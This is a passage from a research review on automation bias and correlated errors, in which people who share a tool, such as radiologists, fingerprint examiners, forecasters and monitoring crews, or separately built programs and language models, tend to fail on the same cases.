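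The eight flights contained 100 events. The monitor failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka warned the students who had the monitor that it could make both kinds of mistake, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Students who were unsure could check both on the same screen.

On average, aided students missed 41 per cent of the six events that the monitor failed to announce (omission errors), while unaided students missed 3 per cent. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the monitor's six wrong instructions (commission errors). Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. The 60 per cent in the three-cell example falls between the aided students' two error rates.

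Strigini and colleagues cautioned that a person and a machine may fail together simply because a case is hard for both. Shared difficulty can't explain Skitka's result, because she chose which events the monitor would miss, and students working without the monitor caught nearly all of them.

The monitor still helped overall. Aided students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.7. The aided group did much better on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly but worse on the other 12.

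The students guessed that the monitor announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They relied on it anyway, and those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up study, Skitka found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

### Cancers that the program did not mark

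Skitka's students had ten minutes of practice, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of trained professionals. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested people who read breast X-rays for a living. They worked in the same City University group as Strigini and wanted to estimate, for the group's model, how often a reader misses a cancer that the program has failed to mark. A clinical trial with 50 readers had found that the program made no overall difference to their accuracy, but it included only about 16 cancers that the program missed.

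Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included far more of the program's failures than usual. Twenty readers who saw the cases with the program's output recalled only 52 per cent of the cancers. That rate was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to assess the same films without the program, and they recalled 68 per cent.

| What the program did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the program | Recalled by readers without it |
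|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Left the films unmarked (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The researchers thought of the second study only after seeing the first and could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, which weakens the comparison. The unaided readers did nine points better even on cancers that the program had marked correctly. That difference could be chance, but these readers also recalled slightly more healthy women, so they may have been more willing to recall anyone. If so, the program's failures account for perhaps 16 of the 25 points in the bottom row.

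After six senior readers re-examined the films, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the 30 cancers probably could not be seen on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers using the program recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54 per cent for readers without it.

All 20 aided readers failed to recall two of the cancers, while six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one of these and four recalled the other. This is how a common-mode failure would look, but both cancers were among the hardest in the set. Unaided readers also recalled about 12 per cent of healthy women whose films the program had left unmarked, and at that rate about two of the 19 would have recalled each cancer by chance.

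Experienced readers may have been swayed by a missing mark because the program put an average of two marks on each case, most of them false alarms. Readers could learn that a mark meant little and that a film with no marks was probably normal. This was a reasonable lesson from the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases held only one or two unmarked cancers, but the new set held nine. Of the ten aided readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before. It had missed two-thirds, compared with about a third in the trial.

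Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a film the program has not marked could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader might stop searching too soon, or might find something doubtful and then dismiss it because the program didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a newer eye-tracking study that avoids the problem of comparing different groups. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. Their eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that it affected how they searched as well as how they judged. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it is better evidence than the 2004 comparison, which is now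 mainly useful as an early warning.

### Wrong suggestions

Automated tools can supply a specific wrong label as well as omit a mark that would have given the reader a hint. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

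Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. In Strigini and colleagues' model, the importance of the machine, t, is the difference between the two rates, which is 0.60 for the inexperienced group, 0.57 for the moderately experienced and 0.37 for the very experienced.

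There are three reasons not to apply these gaps directly to a screening programme, where they would be alarming. No AI produced the suggestions, so the experiment can't show which mammograms a real AI would get wrong, or whether its mistakes would look as plausible. The two rates also come from different mammograms, so harder images could explain part of the gap. Finally, no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

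Another problem is that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong (30 per cent), far more than a clinic would tolerate. At that rate, a t of 0.60 lowers an inexperienced radiologist's average accuracy by 18 percentage points. If the tool were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the same t would lower it by 1.2 points.

Even that rescaling assumes that people would follow a rarely wrong tool as often as a frequently wrong one. A radiologist who sees a bad suggestion every few cases may become wary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. That fits the earlier example in which cells trusted an improved tool more. The experiment shows that radiologists of every level can be badly misled, but it doesn't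 show how often this would happen at work.

Experience made a larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without AI annotations. Some annotations were false positives, such as one marking a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a vessel branches. On scans with false annotations, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 out of 30 without the AI to 7 out of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers gave 19 both times. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, so the lack of any effect among very experienced readers is encouraging but far from conclusive.

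### A misleading order

A tool can influence people without recommending anything. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. A human examiner then compares each candidate with the print from the scene.

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 candidate prints each, 55,200 comparisons in all, as part of their normal casework. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom before the examiners saw the lists. The prints stayed the same, so a perfectly careful examiner would have reached the same conclusions whatever the order.

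Position on the list changed how often examiners wrongly ruled out the true match or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications, in which an examiner matches the print to the wrong person, were more common near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Examiners seem to have treated a high rank as evidence, but it is harder to tell whether they looked less carefully at the lower candidates or set a lower standard for the upper ones.

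Of these experiments, this one comes closest to ordinary professional work, because the participants were handling their usual caseload. Its result also suggests that removing scores and labels from the screen may not solve the problem. A queue of satellite detections sorted by threat level could have the same effect on a warning analyst, even with the threat levels hidden.

### Friend or foe

Military identification tasks are closer to missile warning in subject, though not necessarily in realism. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had a time limit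 of 7 or 10 seconds.

After each answer, most respondents received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right. Respondents switched their answers 23 per cent of the time.

The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

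Their main measure is switching, though, which is a mistake only if the first answer was right. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds correct, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The survey is therefore much better evidence of what makes people more or less willing to listen to a machine than of how often a competent analyst would abandon a correct judgment. Because respondents committed to an answer before getting the advice, the survey may also understate the influence of advice that arrives first.

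Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

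The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI, they switched 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested one and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The comparable members of the public made almost no distinction between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent correct during practice, against 52 per cent in the other survey. And classifying aircraft for a little course credit is very different from having three minutes, as an officer, to assess a possible nuclear attack.

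### Wrong advice from language models

The tools in the older experiments signalled an event, marked an image or suggested a category. A language model can also supply a fluent argument for its conclusion, which might make a wrong answer harder to resist. There is little direct evidence so far on whether fluency has this effect, but there is evidence that doctors, even after training, follow wrong advice from language models.

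Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group could consult a language model's ordinary suggestions while working through six written cases. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions for three of the cases. Physicians in that group reasoned less accurately, although they were free not to consult the model. The 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent this effect. The trial doesn't show whether training reduced it, because every participant had taken the course.

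In another experiment that Sánchez reports, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which casts some doubt on the idea that people are especially deferential to machines. If people give similar weight to any authoritative opinion, passing an early verdict from one command post to the others could mislead them much as a classifier would.

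### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion when the adviser is a program. In Sánchez's clearest example, a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with the usual reference sources, and half of them were also given GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

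Access to a model that diagnosed better than they did thus helped the physicians little or not at all. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their own first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Their trial did not test these explanations, and only the last two involve ignoring good advice.

Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both samples, occurring in about 44 per cent of rounds with AI advice for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. Those figures are probably too high, because the AI was right in roughly half the rounds, and people would have had to reject correct advice about nine times in ten to produce them. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that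 their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Rejecting correct machine output can be as deadly as following incorrect output. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

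### What decides which error dominates

Skill at the task seems to offer the most protection against wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted it better than inexperienced ones in both imaging experiments. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. But even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

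A person who is sure of their own answer will resist good advice as well as bad, so raising confidence may only replace the error of accepting bad advice with the error of rejecting good advice. General warnings that AI is unreliable may have the same effect. To reduce both errors at once, a reviewer needs some way to tell which particular outputs are wrong.

That should be easier when the output takes little effort to check. Sánchez suggests this as a reason why AI has helped doctors find growths during colonoscopy, where they can look directly at the spot the program has flagged, but has not clearly helped with open-ended diagnosis. Skitka's students are a counterexample. They only had to glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. They were busy with the joystick, which competed for their attention with even this easy check.

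Time pressure probably makes people more likely to follow a machine's advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

The aid's record may matter most for missile warning, because it can cause both errors in the same person. Alberdi's readers had learned to discount the program's marks, which were usually false alarms, and to trust the program when it marked nothing, because it was usually correct. Warning crews have even more one-sided experience, with many false alarms and no missed attacks. If they learn as the mammogram readers did, they will doubt alarms and trust the system when it raises none. That might protect against a false alarm but make a missed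 attack more likely. This is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment on warning crews.

### Why the direction of error matters

Most of these experiments report an average effect on one person. For parallel cells, it matters more whether the tool pushes everyone towards the same mistake. In the three-cell example, such a push made unanimous errors about 140 times as common as among independent cells of the same accuracy.

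In the eye-tracking study, readers missed 29 per cent of the relevant cancers without the AI and 61 per cent with it. If three such readers examined one of those cancers and erred independently, all three would miss it 2.4 per cent of the time without the AI and 23 per cent with it. The AI therefore roughly doubles the risk that a single reader misses the cancer, but raises the risk that all three miss it more than ninefold.

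When a tool pushes reviewers' errors in the same direction, it also removes the disagreement that might have exposed them. If two fingerprint examiners each picked a wrong candidate at random from a list of 15, they would probably pick different ones, and a supervisor would see that something was wrong. If both lean towards the top of the same list, they are more likely to pick the same wrong person and appear to confirm each other.

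Ignoring good machine advice usually carries less risk of common-mode failure than following bad advice, because reviewers who fall back on their own judgment often make different mistakes. But they can still fail together if they all have the same reason to ignore the advice. For example, if a sensor has produced many false alarms, every cell may dismiss its next alarm even when it is real.

Tests of new tools can miss all this if they measure only accuracy and consistency. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes a study in which 15 physicians assessed 900 breast lesions on ultrasound with and without AI support. With it, their accuracy rose from 0.83 to 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and agreement between them rose from 0.54 to 0.68. Elnaeem treats the greater consistency as the tool's main clinical benefit. For double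 reading, the value of that consistency depends on how much of the new agreement was on lesions that the AI got wrong, which neither figure measures.

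## Experiments and field data on people who share a tool

Few researchers have tested whether extra reviewers still catch one another's mistakes when they all use the same tool. Most of the experiments put two people in charge of one automated system. The closest evidence on analysts working in parallel comes from studies of forecasting teams and from experiments that gave many people the same AI advice to study other questions.

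### Two people watching one monitor

Skitka repeated her simulated flights with crews. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. Everyone flew four flights with the automated monitor, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map, and also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

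Having a co-pilot made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error. Crews and solo flyers together averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six.

The experiment was large enough to detect a big benefit from the second person, but not a small one. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses 31 per cent. Two such people watching independently would both miss about 10 per cent, or 0.6 events. Given how widely Skitka's scores varied, 48 pairs and 48 people alone would very probably have been enough to detect a difference that large. If a co-pilot prevented only half an error per session, the benefit could easily have gone undetected. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe teams and people alone as equally likely to make both errors, but the lack of a significant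 difference doesn't establish that.

Skitka also tested three kinds of training. She told one group that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Only the third group made fewer commission errors, following 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the group told that they could check. Their training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction prompts people to look at something, while an unannounced event does not. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no effect.

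Each crew gave only one answer because only the pilot pressed the buttons. A co-pilot who noticed a mistake could prevent an error only by speaking up and persuading the pilot. The experiment therefore tests joint monitoring and can't show how often two people would separately reach the same wrong verdict. Its results apply more to two officers at one console than to two command posts that each report their own assessment.

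NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots in two-person crews. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem for them too, so the students' inexperience can't be the whole explanation. But no pilots flew alone for comparison, so the simulation can't show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

### When sharing the work reduces effort

Skitka's co-pilots may have believed the monitor or left the watching to the pilot. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested whether sharing a task reduces effort by counting how often people checked an automated system that never made a mistake. Since there was no wrong output to mislead anyone, any difference had to come from how the participants divided the work.

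The 36 participants, all but one students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers in turn, and participants could verify each diagnosis by clicking to reveal two readings. Some believed they alone were responsible for checking the diagnoses. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result counted. A screen separated the partners, and they could not talk.

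People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. The gap widened as the session went on. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone.

The partners did not skip the same diagnoses more often than chance would predict. Two people who each check 85 of 144 diagnoses, chosen independently, should cover about 119 between them, and the partners covered slightly more than that. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as many diagnoses as the people working alone, so the pair lost coverage because each partner checked fewer.

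*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks than people working alone, and each found 25 per cent fewer of the failures. Together, the pair did no better than one person. People who worked in pairs but expected individual feedback each performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

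If each partner finds 25 per cent fewer failures than they would alone, most of the benefit of having a partner is lost. If someone working alone finds 80 per cent of failures, two such people with independent lapses would find 96 per cent between them at the same level of effort. With the 25 per cent loss, each finds 60 per cent, and together they find 84 per cent.

Larger crews could do even worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. For example, if one person catches 90 per cent of faults and each addition lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people catch about 94 per cent between them, but four catch only 91 per cent and five catch 83 per cent.

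Individual feedback may be practical even in a warning centre that never sees a real attack. A supervisor could record which raw data each officer opened and discuss the record with that officer. But officers who already expect scrutiny of their individual decisions may loaf less than the people in these experiments, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much a centre would gain.

### Lost effort and shared wrong cues

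A shared wrong cue can make reviewers miss the same things even if none of them works less, whereas loafing makes each reviewer miss more. Suppose two analysts each open the infrared image for 60 per cent of events and rely on the classifier's label for the rest. If they choose independently which images to open, both will skip the image for 16 per cent of events. If they instead both skip the 40 per cent of events that the classifier labels "harmless", each opens as many images as before, but nobody looks at the images for those events, including every attack wrongly labelled harmless.

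Feedback about effort would not reveal this problem, because both analysts would appear equally diligent in the two situations. A better safeguard would be to require each analyst to examine some randomly chosen events, so that labeling an event harmless would not guarantee that everyone skipped its image. Better still, an analyst could examine some of these events without seeing the label.

Both problems can occur at once. When the monitor was silent, Skitka's pilots and co-pilots had the same reason to relax, and each could also assume that the other was watching. She recorded one response per crew and did not measure how closely each person watched, so her data are not enough to separate the two effects.

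### Forecasters who see each other's forecasts

Forecasting tournaments come closer to parallel cells because every participant submits a separate judgment on the same question, and the organisers eventually learn the answer. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, analysed one of the largest, the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people estimated the chances of political and economic events. Some worked in teams and could see their teammates' forecasts.

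The analysis of teams covers 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams. Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people on different teams in the same year. For groups of three, the ratio was 1.21. Because some questions are hard for everybody, Beaumaster and Schrater measured these shared errors against a model that accounted for each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy.

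To illustrate such a ratio, suppose each forecaster is wrong on 20 per cent of questions and two people on different teams are wrong together on 8 per cent. At 1.15 times that rate, two teammates would be wrong together on 9.2 per cent. Their error correlation would be 0.33 instead of 0.25, which would reduce the effective number of reviewers in a group of three from 2.0 to 1.8. This loss is modest, and much smaller than in the three-cell example.

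Beaumaster and Schrater can't conclude that seeing each other's forecasts caused the extra shared errors, because the project may not have assigned people to teams at random. People with similar views or interests may have ended up on the same teams and would have made similar mistakes even without seeing each other's forecasts. Even if assignment was random, teammates could also have influenced one another by exchanging arguments or articles. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning people to teams and randomly varying what each team could see.

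The evidence on training is stronger because the project did assign training at random. Two forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than two with different training (ratio 1.00, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.996 to 1.006). Beaumaster and Schrater conclude that people share errors when they share an information channel, but not when they share only a method.

That conclusion may not hold for every kind of training. The forecasters learned general methods, such as how to reason about probabilities, which don't determine the answer to any particular question. The course in the pipeline case taught analysts how to read a particular signal, so it could lead them all to make the same error.

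These teams had no machine assessment to share. If the result applies to missile warning, reading NORAD's analysis could make the command posts slightly more likely to err together, even without a classifier.

### Have language models spread their errors to forecasters?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave forecasters access to the same machine advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looks for ChatGPT's influence on Metaculus, a public site that combines people's estimates of the chances of events. It compares the site's forecasts with those of three language models, whose errors were strongly correlated with one another.

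Spiro selected 179 questions that were open both before and after the release. For each, he took the last combined forecast before November 2022 and the first one after 1 February 2023. If the crowd's earlier forecast was 40 per cent and the models' forecast was 60, influence from language models should have raised the crowd's later forecast.

The crowd tended to move in the models' direction, but that could happen without any influence if both were moving towards the truth as new evidence arrived. After Spiro controlled for each question's outcome, the crowd moved only 0.23 percentage points for every ten points of difference between its earlier forecast and the models' forecast. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

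Spiro estimates that the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and he calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Still, forecasters on the site were not adopting the models' views wholesale. A large early effect is unlikely, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a movement of 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them for every ten-point gap.

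The timing further limits what the test can show. The later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people may have been using it for forecasting. Spiro generated the models' forecasts in 2025, using models that nobody could have used in early 2023. If the original ChatGPT made different mistakes from these models, the test could have missed its influence. The newer models' training data may also have included the outcomes of some questions, which would make it harder to tell whether people's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts or towards the truth.

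People on Metaculus are also unlikely to copy a language model, because the site's crowd was much more accurate than any of the three models Spiro tested. The site combines forecasts with a median that gives recent ones more weight, so a minority could copy a model without moving the result much. Because Spiro studied the combined forecast, he could not see whether individual forecasters had begun to make the same mistakes as each other more often.

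Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models erred. Before ChatGPT's release, both overestimated the chances of technology events by about 25 percentage points on average. Across five topics, the correlation between the crowd's average errors and the models' was 0.87 before the release and −0.28 afterwards. If language models had been spreading their errors to people, the correlation should have risen. Spiro suggests that the models had already learned common human biases from their training text.

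Five topics are too few to support a strong conclusion. Leaving out technology lowers the earlier correlation from 0.87 to about 0.55, and the later figure for health comes from only six questions. The change between the two periods was not statistically significant. But if Spiro's explanation is right, a language model would be a poor check on a group of analysts even if nobody copied it, because it would tend to confirm the biases they already shared.

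### Separate people with the same machine advice

The most useful experiment would give the same machine advice to several people working separately, give no advice to others, and measure how much the advice raised the correlation between people's errors. No such experiment appears to have been published.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, came closest to testing common-mode failure among people who share a tool. They found that AI advice made people individually more accurate but also made their choices more alike, so each person contributed less knowledge that the AI lacked. In simulations based on their experimental data, crowds with AI advice did far worse than crowds without it. Personalised advice worked well for both individuals and crowds.

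Group size could explain the apparent conflict with the three-cell example, where a shared tool halved the majority's error rate. Three people have few independent errors to cancel out, so better individual accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence. A large crowd can cancel many more errors, so it loses more when its members start to think alike. Some of the convergence may also have been on right answers, which would not make errors more correlated.

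*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments, which people made with and without an AI's recommendation. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether someone would be rearrested. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. Its advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong.

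Berger and colleagues did not calculate how often several people would be wrong together, but their averages allow an approximate estimate. Before seeing any advice, people were wrong on about 27 per cent of the cases that the AI got right and 43 per cent of those it got wrong. The table applies the effects of advice to three people, assuming that their errors are linked only by whether the AI is right. Its last row measures the AI's influence differently, by how often people changed their minds after the AI disagreed with them. People who were wrong switched to its correct advice 34 per cent of the time, and people who were right switched to its wrong advice about 20 per cent of the time.

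| Arrangement | One person wrong | All three wrong | Share of unanimous errors on cases the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 31% | 3.5% | 55% |
| With advice, using the change in accuracy | 28% | 3.5% | 77% |
| With advice, using how often people changed their minds | 26% | 4.2% | 89% |

Each person improves, but the chance that all three are wrong stays the same or rises by about a fifth. Unanimous errors also become more concentrated on the cases the AI gets wrong. The true rates of unanimous error are probably higher in every row, because some cases are hard for everyone for reasons unrelated to the AI. The pattern resembles the three-cell example, but the effect is much weaker because these people usually kept their own answers when the AI disagreed.

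Berger and colleagues were more interested in a design in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks any tie. They simulated this by recombining judgments that people had made without advice. In all ten datasets, the design was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But on cases that the AI got wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. As in double reading, nobody reviews a mistake that the first person and the AI share.

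An organisation that makes thousands of routine decisions might accept worse results when the AI is wrong in exchange for higher average accuracy, while one that fears a single catastrophic mistake might prefer the reverse.

Existing data may be enough for a first measurement of error correlation. In five of the ten datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the rate at which two people are wrong together is the squared share of people who were wrong on each case, averaged over all cases. Comparing this rate with and without advice would show how much the advice changed it. Researchers would still need a new experiment to test analysts under the time pressure of a warning centre, with planted errors rare enough that the analysts had reason to trust the tool.

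## Whether different tools, or people without tools, fail on different cases

An organisation whose shared tool can make every cell wrong at once could give each cell a different tool, or give one cell no tool. Either remedy works only if the cells then err on different cases. In the three-cell example, an unaided cell prevented most unanimous errors, but far fewer if it also struggled with the events that the tool got wrong. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently.

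### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

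The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess was far greater for groups of three or more, which failed together on 704 inputs when less than one would be expected.

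Versions written in different states still failed on the same inputs. One Californian version failed 97 times, and a particular Virginian version failed on 94 of those inputs. Some of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. The program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Other joint failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the code that happened to affect the same inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard cases would predict.

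Voting among versions still helped a great deal. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, a majority would have failed on only about one, so assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

The result annoyed advocates of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. The critics called the students' programming casual, the 200 acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small to allow much variety. They thought a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own later experiment, six teams' programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of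 faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so it did not matter whether the faults were identical. The UCLA experiment had not reported failure rates or tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which limited how much the teams' programs could differ.

The best evidence against the critics came from NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 versions by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, the results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. A better process might still make joint failures rarer, and both experiments used small programs. Michael Lyu, another critic, later wrote *An Experimental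 Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* with Cai and Vouk, and it still describes fault correlation as a matter of debate.

N-version programming had been used mostly in safety-critical engineering because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models can write extra versions cheaply. But the extra versions add little reliability if the models all make the same mistakes.

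### Language models from different companies

Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions that had already been settled. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Between pairs of models, the errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

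The 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because any two forecasters' errors depend partly on the same outcomes. Suppose two people know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen, and each independently picks a random figure within about 10 points of 50 per cent for each event. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99, because both forecasts are far too low whenever the event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, for whom he cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way.

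Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were right and almost certain. Without those questions the correlation was 0.78, so obvious leaks did not produce the result. This check can't detect a leak that only changed a forecast slightly.

Developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones, but there is no reason to assume that the newer models' errors are less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on three datasets and found that errors were more correlated among the more accurate models. Errors were also more correlated among models with shared characteristics, but those known characteristics explained only a third to two-thirds of the variation. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave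 the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two. An organisation that buys tools from two suppliers may therefore get tools that make nearly all the same errors.

Newer measurements come from panels of AI judges, which are language models that grade text or other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the mistakes on those items, a judge wrongly chose the label "contradiction", so the judges shared a bias toward that label as well as a set of hard cases.

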